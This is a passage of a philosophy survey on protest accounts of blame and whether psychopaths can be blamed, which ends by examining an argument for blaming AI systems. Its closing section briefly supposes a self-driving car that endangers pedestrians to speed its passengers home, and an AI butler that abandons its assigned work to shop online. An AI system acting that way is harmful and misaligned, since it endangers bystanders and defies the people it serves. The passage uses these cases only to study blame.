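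Smith's defenders could answer that blame has a more complex function, which is to get acknowledgment from both the wrongdoer and the community, or from the community alone if the wrongdoer is incapable of it. Macnamara anticipates this answer. She thinks that nobody should combine an object's functions into a complex one unless the complex one explains something about why such objects exist that the separate ones would not. A claw hammer, for example, has two functions, driving nails in and pulling them out. Her rule is reasonable, but if blame has two functions, one involving the wrongdoer and the other involving the community, it is unclear why someone who can't help with the first should be ineligible for blame that can still succeed at the second.

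She objects more directly that the desire within an emotion should not depend on who is available. If that is right, a person who resents the slaveholders still wants them to acknowledge what they did. Helen's case seems to support this.

Smith could say that the desire never varies because it is only a desire for somebody's acknowledgment. This reply is unconvincing because a victim whose friends all agree that she was wronged, while the wrongdoer sneers at her, usually still wants something from him. Smith recognises this when she makes his acknowledgment the primary aim.

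A better reply is that blame, for Smith, is not a single emotion. Macnamara assumes that blame is resentment or indignation, and notes that Smith rejects this assumption. If blame is any change of attitude that serves as protest, then Helen's diary and the crowd in Bristol are both cases of blame but may involve quite different desires. This answers the objection for blame in general but perhaps not for resentment, which may always include a wish for the wrongdoer's reply. Smith could accept that and add that it is not improper to want what one can't have, as mourners do. But the wrongdoer would then be an addressee whenever someone resents him, and Smith would have to argue that an addressee need not be able to reply.

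Macnamara can cite Smith's own words against Smith when she argues that holding people responsible is directed at them. Smith complains that Scanlon's account leaves out any attempt to communicate "to the blameworthy agent one's repudiation of her conduct". But people who blame the slaveholders do not communicate anything to them either. Smith should probably say instead that Scanlon leaves out any attempt to communicate one's repudiation to anyone. That would still be an objection to his account, because the mother who visits her son in prison may not be repudiating his crime to anybody.

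Holding people responsible does not seem to require that they hear about it. Jefferson mentions C. A. Campbell, who observed in 1951 that nobody can now improve a dead man's motives, and took this to be a problem for theories that tie responsibility to the usefulness of punishment. His objection works because people do hold the dead responsible. If an inquiry into a shipwreck finds that the captain, who drowned, ignored warnings, it holds him responsible for his passengers' deaths and reports this to their families. There is nothing odd about addressing the finding to others. Smith can answer Campbell's objection.

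Macnamara's last objection is that blaming the dead seems apt only because it is accurate about the past. Smith can agree that accuracy matters, since her own definition begins with a judgment that someone is blameworthy. But accuracy alone does not explain why angry protest seems apt against Colston and rather pointless against Aristotle, since it may be just as accurate to say that Aristotle was wrong about slavery. Smith can explain the difference by what living people still need to acknowledge in each case. Macnamara might reply that protest in Bristol is merely more useful, but on Smith's view acknowledgment is the aim of the protest rather than a useful side effect.

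But Macnamara is right that the dead are a poor test. The slaveholders were once able to answer, since they could have read what abolitionists wrote about them and been ashamed. Their case supports the view that people can properly blame someone who can no longer answer, but it does not show that they can properly blame someone who never could.

### Who can be a target

Smith is more permissive than Macnamara about who can be the addressee of blame, but she still limits who or what can be its target. Suppose everyone in a village agrees that a widow's curse killed the cattle and that she wronged their owners. The owners get all the acknowledgment they could want from others, but they are still mistaken, because she did nothing to the cattle. A protest can't make its target blameworthy, however many people join it. Jefferson sees a related danger in blaming the dead for the sake of the living,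 who may come to use the dead merely as symbols of wrongdoing. She asks blamers to keep to what the dead actually did and believed.

In earlier work, Smith held that a person is blameworthy for something if she is answerable for it and it violates a moral norm. Being answerable means, roughly, that it makes sense to ask her to justify herself. Answerability requires competence with reasons, but perhaps not moral competence. Macnamara counts Smith, Scanlon and Matthew Talbert among the philosophers who reject the view that psychopaths are not morally responsible.

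Hieronymi, who first described resentment as protest, gives some support to a requirement of this kind in a later paper, *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* (2007). She argues that people can properly blame someone who was unable to do better at the time. She points out that people usually learn to sing or write well because someone demands more of them than they can yet do, and she sees no good reason why moral demands should be different. But she does require that the person blamed have the general ability to stand in relationships with others. Among other things, they must be able to form and revise beliefs and intentions, and to recognise other people as conscious creatures with beliefs and intentions of their own.

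One of Hieronymi's examples is a woman who thinks that another drink is worth more than her obligations to other people. A momentary lapse of this kind need not much affect how others deal with her. If the attitude is settled, they have more reason to react to it, even though she may find it harder to change. Hieronymi treats blame here as a reaction to the quality of someone's will. She grants that punishing people may be unfair if they had no real chance to avoid it.

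None of this shows that a psychopath's conduct can contain a claim about someone's moral standing. Hieronymi remarked in her paper on forgiveness that people rarely resent what children or the "psychologically infirm" do to them, because the claims of such people do not carry enough weight. Michael McKenna goes further. Macnamara reports his view that blaming people who lack moral competence misrepresents them as having shown the relevant kind of ill will. If he is right, their acts make no claim for anyone to protest, even if every bystander agrees that the victim deserved better.

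## Matthew Talbert on protest that the wrongdoer cannot understand

Matthew Talbert thinks that a psychopath can wrong someone in a way she has reason to protest, and that her protest can be apt even if the psychopath will never understand it. The psychopath in this debate is an idealised figure. Talbert (2021) describes him in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* as a generally rational person who has no moral competence and cannot see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. He can still make plans and carry them out, and he knows that a punch hurts.

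Talbert developed this view in two earlier papers. In "Blame and Responsiveness to Moral Reasons" (2008), he argued that blaming a wrongdoer can have a point even if it fails to move him. In "Moral Competence, Moral Blame, and Protest" (2012), he explained what that point might be.

### Washington and Du Bois

In his 2012 paper, Talbert distinguishes two things people may be doing when they blame. Sometimes they make what he calls "Watsonian demands", after Gary Watson, and want the wrongdoer to be sorry or to reform. At other times they engage in "Du Boisian protest". Macnamara reports that someone who protests in this way need not be trying to convert the wrongdoer, and may simply be affirming her own moral standing and strengthening her commitment to it.

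Talbert takes this idea from Bernard Boxill, whose *Self-Respect and Protest* (1976) discusses a dispute between Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois at the turn of the twentieth century. Both accepted that protest could help to right an injustice, but they disagreed about whether a person should keep protesting when he could do nothing decisive to end the wrong himself. Washington thought that such a person should stay silent and wait for his opportunity. If he went on "advertising his wrongs", he would be relying on other people's sympathy instead of his own efforts, which Washington found servile. Du Bois denied that protest was an appeal for sympathy. He thought that anyone who never openly expressed his outrage at injustice would eventually lose his self-respect, however hard he fought injustice in other ways.

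Boxill sides with Du Bois and argues that people have reason to protest both to show self-respect and to know that they have it. The second reason is especially useful to Talbert. A man who puts up with insults in silence may tell himself that he is biding his time, but after some years he may be unsure whether he has come to accept them. Protesting gives him some evidence that he hasn't, even if the people who insult him take no notice.

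Smith's account lets blamers seek acknowledgment from the community when the wrongdoer can't give it. On Talbert's account, they may not be seeking acknowledgment from anyone. Suppose the cleaner whom the manager mocked is alone in the corridor after the meeting, and says aloud that he had no business talking to her like that. Du Bois wanted people to protest openly, and it is hard to show self-respect when nobody is there to see it. But she can still remind herself that she deserves better. Macnamara thinks that blame which seeks no reply of any kind isn't communication, although Talbert describes it as if it were. Talbert could accept this correction, and his disagreement with the communicative account would then be clearer.

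Her more serious objection is that people don't decide to feel resentment in order to achieve something. They can choose whether to confront a wrongdoer or complain to a friend, but not whether to be resentful. So a difference in aims can't distinguish two kinds of resentment, though it may distinguish two ways of expressing blame. This objection seems right, but Talbert could respond by adopting Hieronymi's view that resentment is a protest because of the judgment it contains, whatever the resentful person hopes to gain. He would then have to show that this judgment can be true of a psychopath.

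Boxill's argument doesn't show that. The white Americans Du Bois criticised could understand him, and some did. Self-respect also gives people a reason to protest but doesn't determine whom they should protest against. A man could restore his self-respect by denouncing a neighbour who had never harmed him, but that wouldn't make the neighbour blameworthy.

### The prisoners and the guards

In the 2008 paper, Talbert imagines prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp condemning the guards who are murdering them. In the passage that Macnamara quotes, Talbert says their condemnation expressed the conviction that this treatment was impermissible and a demand for recognition of their standing as human beings. He doesn't think the condemnation became pointless when it failed to move the guards. Perhaps someone could have made the guards see their crimes for what they were, but Talbert finds it strange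 to suppose that only "the psychologically improbable possibility of a last-moment conversion" made it appropriate to blame them.

A demand for recognition sounds closer to Watson's view than to Du Bois's, since people normally demand recognition from somebody. Talbert can use his later distinction to say that the prisoners were partly making a demand on the guards, which failed, and partly affirming their own standing, which they could do whether or not the guards listened.

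In the 2012 paper, Talbert considers the obvious reply that people usually can't know in advance that their blame will fail, so perhaps the chance of success is enough to make it reasonable. He responds with the case of a morally competent wrongdoer who we firmly believe will not respond, and finds it implausible that blaming this person would be wrong. He concludes that blame need not be inapt when contrition and reform are "unachieved or unachievable".

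Talbert's opponents will object to the word "unachievable". The case of the guards shows that blame can be apt when it doesn't produce contrition, but Talbert needs it to be apt even when nothing could. Watson calls this a "categorically different" way of being unreachable, since a guard has some moral concern to return to and a psychopath has none. Macnamara admits that this difference alone doesn't show what is wrong with blaming a psychopath, and she relies on her claim that such blame is a misinvocation.

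This does answer the argument as Talbert first put it. He argues that because failure does not make blame inapt, incapacity does not either. That would follow if his opponents objected to blaming psychopaths only because such blame is bound to fail, but they don't. Similarly, a vote for a candidate with no hope of winning is still valid, but that doesn't make a vote for a horse valid, even though neither the candidate nor the horse gets elected.

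But the reply doesn't end the disagreement. If a chance of success isn't what makes the guards proper targets of blame, then Watson and Macnamara need another reason to care so much about an ability that the guards never use. Macnamara sees that Talbert could use his example again to argue that if the guards are eligible for blame despite being unreachable, then being unreachable can't make anyone ineligible. She answers that a person can be eligible for a role and still perform it badly. That is true, but her answer assumes that the role of the person blamed is to give uptake, and someone who thinks that blame can be Du Boisian protest has no reason to assume this.

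Suppose two guards beat a prisoner, who doesn't know that one of them is a psychopath. The prisoner condemns them both. On Macnamara's view, his condemnation of the psychopath is a mistake, though an innocent one. If he found out, he would have good reason to stop appealing to that guard's conscience. It is much less clear that he should stop insisting, to himself or to other prisoners, that the guard has no right to beat him. Talbert would say that the prisoner is still blaming the guard. Macnamara could call it something else, and the example doesn't show which of them is right. But it suggests that the prisoner can still do something important that doesn't depend on the guard's ability to feel guilty.

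### What Mr Potter thinks of George Bailey

Protest is apt only if there is something in the wrongdoer's conduct to protest against, and Talbert finds this in the wrongdoer's judgments about reasons. Dana Nelkin, who disagrees with him, reconstructs his 2008 argument in a passage that Talbert quotes. A psychopath has no notion of moral standing, so he can't judge that his victim's moral standing is no reason to refrain, but he can judge that wanting a beer is a reason to rob a shop and that the shopkeeper's pain is no reason not to. Talbert thinks that such a judgment conveys contempt. If the robber guides his conduct by reasons and goes ahead knowing that he will hurt someone, he has implicitly judged that her pain doesn't count against doing so.

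In *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, Talbert (2013) applies the same idea to someone more ordinary. In the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, the businessman Mr Potter keeps $8,000 that George Bailey's uncle has mislaid, hoping to ruin George and exploit the town. Talbert supposes that Potter sincerely believes this is permissible, and that his vices prevent him from seeing any reason to reconsider. Neil Levy argues that it would be unfair to blame Potter, because Potter could have acted better only by chance or through a "glitch" in his agency.

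Talbert agrees that nobody could reasonably expect Potter to reform. But he points out that Potter acts as he wants to, for reasons that appeal to him, and treats George's welfare as unimportant. George can accept that nothing in Potter's outlook gave Potter a reason to care about him without accepting that his own welfare is unimportant, so he can reasonably resent being treated as if it were.

Talbert also considers a worry from Bernard Williams, who thought that blame works like advice after the event about what the wrongdoer ought to have done. There is no point in advising someone to do what he can't do. Talbert replies that "he ought not to have done that" can also state a moral fact, such as that George deserves better. Telling Potter this as advice may be futile, but George can still say it as a protest. For Talbert, the most important question is whether George and the people who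 sympathise with him have reasons to object to what Potter did. Whether Potter could recognise those reasons is much less important.

On this account, the wrongdoer's knowledge of what he is doing still matters, but his understanding of morality does not. Talbert discusses parents who forget a child in a hot car. Some of them seem to have cared about the child as much as any parent should, so their mistake doesn't express a judgment that the child is unimportant. He treats Levy's example of plants in the same way. If plants could suffer and nobody knew it, people who trod on them would not be blameworthy. Levy takes this to show that moral ignorance excuses, but Talbert thinks the walkers have an excuse because they don't know they are causing pain. If they knew, and wrongly thought the pain didn't matter, he would count them as blameworthy.

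The judgment also has to be objectionable. People who injure an attacker in self-defence may disregard his objections, and most of us think they are right to. Talbert makes a related point about Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general, whose admirers often say he acted out of loyalty to Virginia. Talbert suspects that if this excuses Lee at all, it is because loyalty is not a repugnant motive. If Lee had fought only out of racial hatred, it would hardly help to say he thought he was doing the right thing.

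Talbert (2023), in *Blaming Reasonable Wrongdoers*, later made the same argument about people who reasonably, but wrongly, believe that they are acting permissibly. The most important objection he considers is that blaming them is unfair. That objection is stronger if blame is a sanction than if it is a protest. If George's friends shun Potter and damage his business, Potter can ask whether he had a fair chance to avoid this, but it would be strange for him to ask the same about George's thinking, "I deserved better."

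### A creature that only wants to eat

If acting as though someone's pain doesn't matter is enough for blame, people could apparently blame sharks. Watson invented a creature called Psychlops to press this problem. Psychlops can judge that a thing's flavour is a reason to eat it and that an action is worth doing if it leads to something tasty, but it can make no other kind of practical judgment. If it eats a man, it acts as though his death doesn't matter, but Watson thinks it is "too simple a creature to be malicious, as distinct from ferocious".

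Nelkin uses Psychlops to argue that lacking respect is quite different from showing disrespect. A pigeon on a war memorial shows the dead neither respect nor disrespect. She thinks the same is true of the psychopath. He clearly fails to respect his victims, but since he cannot see other people's interests as reasons, it is not clear to her that he can show any more ill will than Psychlops can.

Watson himself doesn't draw this conclusion. He observes that psychopaths live among other people as colleagues, competitors and relatives, and have attitudes that affect those relationships. Some enjoy causing pain. They can also oppose a person's aims simply because the aims are hers. Watson therefore thinks psychopaths can be cruel and that their cruelty is attributable to them, but he denies that others can hold them accountable for it. Nelkin thinks they are neither cruel nor accountable. Talbert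 agrees with Watson about the cruelty and thinks it is enough to make resentment appropriate.

Talbert thinks that psychopaths have broader and deeper rational capacities than Psychlops. Psychopaths weigh many kinds of reasons as they navigate human social life, and they can reflect on the pain they cause and endorse it. In the 2013 paper he makes a similar point about a wild animal that injures George. He allows that animals may be sensitive to reasons in some way, but he doesn't think anyone can meaningfully attribute to the animal the judgment that George's injuries don't matter, because evaluative judgments do not inform its behaviour richly or generally enough.

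Talbert drops the requirement that the target of protest be morally competent, but the target must still be broadly rational and act on a judgment that the victim's interests don't count. A shark is therefore not a proper target, however sincerely someone protests against it and however much good protesting does her.

This condition is rather vague, because rational capacities come in degrees and Talbert doesn't say how much breadth or depth is enough. Nor is it obvious why breadth should matter, since Psychlops and the psychopath both give the victim's pain no weight in its own right. The best explanation is probably that Psychlops never considers the pain. A psychopath can think about how much something will hurt, use the victim's fear of it to get what he wants, and still not treat it as a reason to stop. The psychopath is therefore better described than Psychlops as having reached a verdict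 about her. Talbert also relies partly on the idea that psychopaths are much less alien to us than Psychlops is. That seems less helpful, because a creature could be very alien and still consider someone's pain before dismissing it.

### An ability that nobody used

Talbert's reply to Nelkin depends on a comparison between two people who knowingly injure you to help themselves get what they want. Neither stops to ask whether this is justified. One is morally competent and might have realised in other circumstances that it was wrong, while the other is a psychopath and could not have. Both know the same things about what they are doing to you and have the same reasons for doing it. Talbert doesn't believe that the first person's unused ability could make resentment appropriate towards that person alone.

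Nelkin thinks the capacity for moral understanding matters because it makes possible a certain kind of indifference, that of someone who is aware of something "and still does not care". Talbert replies that the competent person in his example isn't aware of it either. Indifference in Nelkin's sense requires actual moral understanding, not just the capacity for it. Her reasoning would therefore confine serious blame to people who know they are doing wrong. Many ordinary wrongdoers don't know this, and Nelkin doesn't want to excuse them all.

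This is a good reply, though Nelkin could answer that the competent person had a fair opportunity to see that the act was wrong and the psychopath had none. But the difference between them would then depend on what others could fairly expect of them, and no longer on whether their conduct shows disrespect. Talbert's argument about Potter was meant to show that people can be blameworthy even when nobody could reasonably expect them to do better.

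Nelkin also argues from a supposed symmetry between cruelty and kindness. She imagines a psychopath who likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing other people enjoy themselves. He gives people pleasure because he enjoys it, never for their sake. Nelkin thinks he isn't kind, and that by the same reasoning the more familiar sort of psychopath isn't cruel.

Talbert complains that she has made this man rather seedy, and suggests giving him a taste for poetry, opera and a glass of wine with dinner. Such a man is at least amiable, and Talbert suspects something like gratitude towards him would be appropriate. When a stranger does us a favour and says it was a pleasure, we can believe him and still be grateful. This example is not entirely convincing, since we usually assume the stranger enjoyed helping us partly because he wished us well. Talbert could instead question the symmetry between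 kindness and cruelty. An act is kind only if the agent does it for someone's sake, and Nelkin admits she isn't sure what the parallel requirement for cruelty would be.

### How much a psychopath's act can express

Even if a psychopath shows some kind of disrespect, whether resentment fits him still depends on what resentment contains. Talbert suggests that it may contain only the thought that someone has intentionally and without justification treated me in a way I did not deserve, which can be true of a psychopath. If resentment contains more than this, he argues, a closely related emotion would still fit, and having it would be very much like blaming someone. He concedes more here than he seems to think, since a defender of the communicative account could agree that the emotion fits but deny that it is blame.

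Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, accepts for the sake of argument that blame responds to what an act expresses, but argues that a psychopath's acts express less than other people's. To intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer, someone has to understand what it is to have a life with plans and projects. Levy thinks many psychopaths don't understand this, partly because they have trouble imagining their own past and future from the inside. One prisoner planned careers in cooking, surgery, aviation and architecture but was qualified for none of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had harmed than about squashing a bug. Levy concludes that such people can intend to cause distress, as one can to an animal, but that they deserve much less blame than other offenders.

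The remark about the bug could support either side. A victim might well say that she is protesting against being treated like a bug. Levy would answer that the man has not demoted her to the level of a bug, because he has never seen much difference between bugs and people. If Levy is right, she is protesting against a more serious insult than the man was capable of. But he knew he was hurting her and did it anyway, so on Talbert's account she still has something to resent. Levy himself thinks that in most cases this calls for weaker resentment rather than none, and he accepts that psychopaths who can plan successfully may deserve more blame than others.

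It is also uncertain how many real psychopaths resemble the one in the philosophers' examples. Children as young as three can tell that hitting someone would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking in class would not. In a small study of prisoners, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths failed to draw this distinction reliably. They tended to treat all the rules as ones that no authority could waive, perhaps because they wanted to seem reformed. Aharoni and colleagues later removed that incentive by telling prisoners that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules said. Psychopathy then made no difference to how well the prisoners sorted the acts. Levy objects that the prisoners only had to predict what most people would think, which an anthropologist can do without sharing a community's morality. If some psychopaths turn out to have enough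 moral competence to feel guilt, Macnamara can allow that people may properly blame them. She and Talbert would then disagree only about psychopaths who cannot feel guilt.

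## The view that protest and blame are different things

Talbert allows that if resentment were not a fitting response to a psychopath, some closely related response still would be. Several philosophers would call that response protest and deny that it is blame. They agree that victims can protest a wrong, aloud or silently, and often should, but they do not think that blaming someone consists in protesting.

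### Chislenko's objections

Eugene Chislenko argued directly in 2019 that protest and blame are different things. He first defended the protest account against critics who doubt that unheard resentment can be a protest, arguing that the idea of inner protest makes sense. For example, a clerk whose supervisor takes credit for her work can say nothing and still refuse to accept that he is entitled to treat her that way, much as people in an audience can disagree with a speaker without raising a hand.

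Chislenko objects that the protest account misdescribes blame. One of his counterexamples is contemptuous blame. Suppose a man learns that his cousin has cheated their aunt out of her savings. He thinks "What else would you expect?" and considers the cousin not worth arguing with. He seems to blame his cousin, but he isn't challenging anything or asking anyone to acknowledge the wrong. Chislenko also appeals to unexpressed blame, some of which may be inner protest, but perhaps not all. A woman might still blame her brother for missing their father's funeral long after she has lost any wish to dispute the matter, even in her own head.

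A defender of the account could reply that "protest" covers any way of being opposed to what someone did. Chislenko thinks this would save the account only by making it too broad to distinguish blame from other kinds of opposition. People can be opposed to a new bypass or a friend's decision to move abroad without blaming anyone for it.

Chislenko also argues that nonviolent resistance in the tradition of Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. typically involves protest without blame. Menges mentions in *How Not to Defend Moral Blame* that Gary Watson had already described the two men as confronting their oppressors without blaming them in an objectionable way. Watson's claim is weaker, because the two men could still have blamed their oppressors in an unobjectionable way.

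King's own words are also consistent with this. In *Tough Love*, Livingston examines King's idea of nonviolence as "aggressive love" and traces it to an earlier generation of Black theologians who had looked to India's struggle against colonial rule. Love of this kind can include reproach. In his letter from Birmingham jail, King protested segregation and also seems to have blamed white moderates, telling them that they had gravely disappointed him.

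Other protests are clearer examples of protest without blame. The Blog of the APA's *What Accountability-Seeking Protest Can Tell Us About Democracy* (2026) mentions people who sit in trees just to stop anyone from cutting them down. A tree sitter can do this without having any opinion of the loggers' characters. But the post is mainly about protest that seeks accountability, which sounds much closer to blame. So political protest probably includes both kinds.

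Chislenko concludes that the relation between protest and blame is practical. He thinks people should in many cases replace blame with protest, rather than define blame as protest.

Critics of the protest view need to say what blame is if it isn't protest. In later work, Chislenko proposes that blame is attention to something as a source of badness. This covers the contemptuous man and the silent sister, but it also covers the dead battery that makes someone late for work, so it does not by itself explain what is special about blaming a person. Brink and Nelkin's "core and syndrome" account is narrower. The core is an aversive attitude towards someone, based on a judgment that he is blameworthy, and the syndrome is the various things that people with this attitude tend to do and feel. On this account, protest often accompanies blame, but blame can occur without it.

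### How Smith and Talbert could answer

The tree sitter example shows only that some protest isn't blame. Smith can agree, because her definition of blame requires a judgment that someone is blameworthy and a change of attitude towards him, as well as protest. All blame could still be protest even if much protest isn't blame.

King is a more difficult case for Smith, because he seems to meet her whole definition of blame. He judged that segregationists were doing wrong, changed how he dealt with them, challenged what their conduct implied about Black Americans, and wanted them and the country to acknowledge the wrong. Smith's best answer is that King did blame them, but renounced hatred and the wish to make them suffer, neither of which is part of blame as she defines it. This answer fits the letter from Birmingham well. But Smith would then have to tell people who say that King protested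 without blaming that they mean only hostile blame, and they seem to understand the word "blame" perfectly well.

She could say that the contemptuous man does challenge something. He may have no interest in arguing with his cousin, but he refuses to accept that it was all right to swindle their aunt. Talbert's idea of protest helps here, because a person can protest in Du Bois's way without wanting the wrongdoer to listen. If the man instead thinks his aunt was a fool who deserved it, and is merely enjoying his own superiority, it is no longer clear that he blames his cousin for wronging her.

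The sister who has stopped disputing anything is the hardest case. Smith might say that the sister would still object if told that her brother had done nothing wrong. But almost anyone who believes an act was wrong would object if someone denied it, including the mother who visits her son in prison. Smith explains the mother's lack of blame by her lack of protest, so Smith can't count such a weak disposition as protest.

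Hieronymi has since revised her view in a way that may help. In a review of a book by Derk Pereboom for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she still holds that resentment functions as a protest in social life, but denies that people resent in order to protest. She compares resentment to her pride in her teenagers' accomplishments, which builds their self-esteem, though she can't be proud of them for that purpose. Similarly, if she decided that a protest would do more harm than good, she would not stop resenting the wrong. On this version, the sister's blame can be a protest even if she no longer wants to challenge anybody, because such attitudes generally function as protest among people. But the protest account would then rest on a claim about function, as Macnamara's does, and its defenders would need evidence that blame's function is protest rather than getting the wrongdoer to feel guilty.

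This view matters for Talbert because he wants to show that psychopaths are blameworthy. If protest and blame are different, he could be right that a victim has good reason to protest against what a psychopath did and still not have shown that she has reason to blame the psychopath.

### Pereboom's protest without desert

Pereboom reaches a similar position from scepticism about free will. He denies that anyone has the control over their actions needed to deserve harm in what he calls the "basic" sense. Someone deserves harm in this sense if the only justification for it is that he knowingly did wrong. A penalty for late homework is different, because it is justified by the good that such penalties do. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered*, Caruso and Pereboom describe desert as the core of the backward-looking part of holding people responsible.

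Pereboom believes that moral anger usually assumes basic desert, and that people should give up this anger. In *The Stance of Moral Protest*, Pereboom (2021) proposes a stance to replace it. Someone who takes this stance opposes an agent for having acted immorally, or for being disposed to, without supposing that the agent deserves to suffer. The reasons for taking it are forward-looking. Pereboom adds restoring the integrity of the victims to his usual reasons for keeping some practices of blame, which are protection, reconciliation and reform. His models are again Gandhi and King.

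He keeps the word "blame" for this stance, so he and Chislenko give opposite descriptions of the same two men. Their disagreement is therefore partly verbal. Both think people can oppose wrongdoing firmly without resentment, and both recommend doing so.

Pereboom's view also changes what counts as uptake. He defines guilt as including the thought that its pain is basically deserved. He would have wrongdoers feel regret instead, which hurts but does not include that thought. This regret probably still requires moral competence, because it is regret for having done wrong. But only some of Pereboom's reasons for protesting depend on the wrongdoer's regret. A psychopath can't be reconciled with his victim in any deep sense, but her protest might still warn others about him or help restore her integrity.

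Hieronymi objects that her own anger is neither a demand for suffering nor a means to an end. Her example is a chauvinist who complains about "having to lower our standards" to promote women, when he is being asked to apply the standards he already applies to men. She doesn't believe he could think differently without a psychological overhaul, which he could neither imagine nor carry out. She resents his disrespect anyway, just as she would distrust an unreliable person who couldn't become more reliable. Her resentment responds to his attitude towards women, whether or not it achieves anything.

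This objection concerns victims whose protest is unlikely to achieve much. If only future benefits can justify a protest, a prisoner whom nobody will ever hear may have little reason to condemn his guards. Pereboom can say that condemning them helps the prisoner keep his integrity. But the prisoner presumably condemns them because of what they are doing to him, and it is odd to make his reason depend on how much he benefits from condemning them.

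Pereboom also argues, on practical grounds, that anger tends to make things worse. Wang offers some support for this in *What Is Counterproductive About Angry Blame?*, arguing that the protest in angry blame can hinder the moral dialogue such blame is also meant to open. Hieronymi replies that if wrongdoers respond badly to anger, perhaps they should learn to be less defensive, rather than their victims learning to be less angry.

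Protest also raises a difficulty about obligation, because protesting against an act seems to involve thinking that the agent ought not to have done it. If "ought" implies "can", and nobody can ever act otherwise than they do, it is unclear how that thought could be true. In *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, Dana Nelkin is inclined to agree with Pereboom that close relationships could survive without retributive emotions, but she questions whether he can give up free will and keep obligation. Pereboom has answered that "ought" can recommend a better way of acting without implying that the person could have acted that way. That may be enough for a protest, if George Bailey can reasonably say that he deserved better from Mr Potter regardless of what Potter was able to see.

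### What victims need from blame

Marianna Leventi starts from people who cannot get away from whoever is harming them. She is mostly interested in recurrent harms, such as small insults that add up when someone hears them every day. Her doctoral thesis at Lund University, *The Victim's Perspective* (Leventi 2025), includes the case of a daughter with a sexist father. The daughter may be unable to leave, and telling her father what she thinks of him could make her life at home worse. Leventi proposes that the daughter can protest against what he did without confronting him. In *Protesting Disengagement*, Leventi (2024) writes that a victim can do this by discussing the event with a third party.

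Leventi follows Hieronymi in holding that protest is directed at the harmful act rather than at the person, but unlike Hieronymi, she separates protest from blame. The separation does not obviously work in this example. If the daughter tells a friend that her father had no right to speak to her like that, and stops confiding in him, Smith would say that she is blaming him and that her friend is the addressee. Leventi could answer that the daughter need not decide whether her father is blameworthy. She may want somebody to agree that the remark was wrong, while leaving open how far his upbringing explains it.

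Leventi sees protest as an additional option for victims, not a replacement for blame. She thinks victims should feel free to blame, and that they may even blame someone whom standard theories would excuse or exempt, because he is connected to the act that hurt them. She is also wary of advice to be moderate, which she notes people often give to victims of racism and sexism. For her, the main attraction of protest is that it can be safer than blame. She briefly suggests that it might also suit cases where the wrongdoer's moral capacities are compromised.

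Such wrongdoers are central to Alexander Edlich's work. His book *The Scope of Moral Protest* (2025) grew out of his 2023 Munich dissertation. Edlich understands protest as taking a stance. Someone who protests against an act commits herself to treating it as morally objectionable, and she can do this without deciding whether the agent is blameworthy. Part of the book therefore deals with moral responses "irrespective of responsibility".

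Edlich devotes a chapter to what he calls Talbert's victim objection, which is that theories that exempt morally incompetent wrongdoers from blame give too little attention to the victims. If George Bailey may not resent Potter, he seems to lose a way of insisting that his welfare matters. Edlich answers that victims can object to what happened and demand redress without blaming anyone. He concludes that protest without blame may be called for more often than people think, including against many wrongdoers whose culpability is in dispute.

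There is good reason not to infer a wrongdoer's blameworthiness from a victim's needs. A woman injured by a careful driver through no fault of his may need money, care and sympathy as badly as the victim of a reckless driver, but her needs don't make the careful driver blameworthy. Talbert's argument about Potter doesn't depend on this inference, however, because he also claims that Potter's conduct expresses contempt. Edlich's answer therefore weakens one reason for thinking that Potter is blameworthy, but leaves Talbert's main reason in place.

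Some victims may also want more than Edlich offers them. McCormick (2024), in *The Problem of Blame*, takes a victim-centred approach too, but uses it to defend angry blame with an argument from empathy. A victim may feel that friends who share her objection but not her anger have not fully taken her side. Many people seem to feel this way, which gives friends a reason to share her anger when the wrongdoer is blameworthy. The reason is weaker when he isn't, since they can take her side without believing something false about him.

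If protest does not presuppose a blameworthy target, it may be available to victims when blame is not. For Leventi, blame is usually unavailable to the victim because it would be dangerous or futile, though it might be fitting. For Edlich, it may be unavailable because the wrongdoer isn't blameworthy. In either case, the victim still needs something objectionable to protest against, and protest may have other conditions too.

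If protest and blame are different things, the prisoner who discovers that one of his guards is a psychopath could accept Macnamara's conclusion that blaming this guard is a mistake and still protest against the beatings. To show that his protest is also a mistake, she would have to show that it is addressed to the guard, as blame is on her account.

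## The case for protesting against AI systems, and whether it shows that protest is fitting

Suppose a self-driving car prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians. Altehenger and Menges (2024) argue in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems* that it can make sense to blame such a car, even if it will never understand the blame. One of their reasons is that blaming is a way of protesting, and they rely on Smith and Talbert to explain how a protest can succeed without a reply from its target.

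Altehenger and Menges consider AI systems that are agents in a thin sense, which they take from the philosopher Christian List. Such a system has states that represent how things are and states that work as goals, and it acts on both. They assume that many existing systems are agents in this sense. Toddlers, psychopaths and many animals are too, so Altehenger and Menges think that being such an agent leaves open whether blame makes sense. List proposed holding AI systems responsible through fines and compensation, perhaps backed by insurance. Altehenger and Menges ask whether people should also blame the systems.

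### An argument from what blame does

The argument has two premises:

1. Practices of blame have several valuable functions.
2. If blame would still serve enough of these functions to have a point when people aim it at a certain kind of thing, then they have a pro tanto reason to extend the practice to things of that kind.

By a valuable function, Altehenger and Menges mean simply a good effect. Macnamara needed evidence that resentment still exists because it has made wrongdoers feel guilty, but they need only show that blame does some good now. They also stay neutral about what blame is, so open anger, silent resentment and calmly unfriending someone can all count. They then ask of six functions whether blame could serve them if its target were an AI system:

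- Retribution: probably not, because blame doesn't seem to harm machines. (They also doubt that harming the guilty is good in itself.)
- Changing the target's behaviour: yes in principle, if engineers build systems that learn from blame.
- Moral conversation: yes, at least among the people who discuss what the machine did.
- Protest: clearly yes.
- Signalling one's values: yes, to victims and bystanders.
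- Managing relationships: yes, to an important extent, because people can revise how far they rely on a system.

Some of these answers support blame less than they seem to. To illustrate the last one, Altehenger and Menges imagine replacing Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, with an AI system. It is supposed to put the staff plan first but starts hunting for online bargains instead, so the household orders a new system. That response is sensible, but people also replace faulty dishwashers without blaming them. Smith's objection to Scanlon applies here, since someone can adjust to a disappointing relationship without blaming anyone. A system could also learn from complaints without anyone resenting it, because a low rating would give it the same information. The case for blame therefore depends mostly on conversation, protest and signalling, all of which can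 work through other people.

### The woman at the crossing

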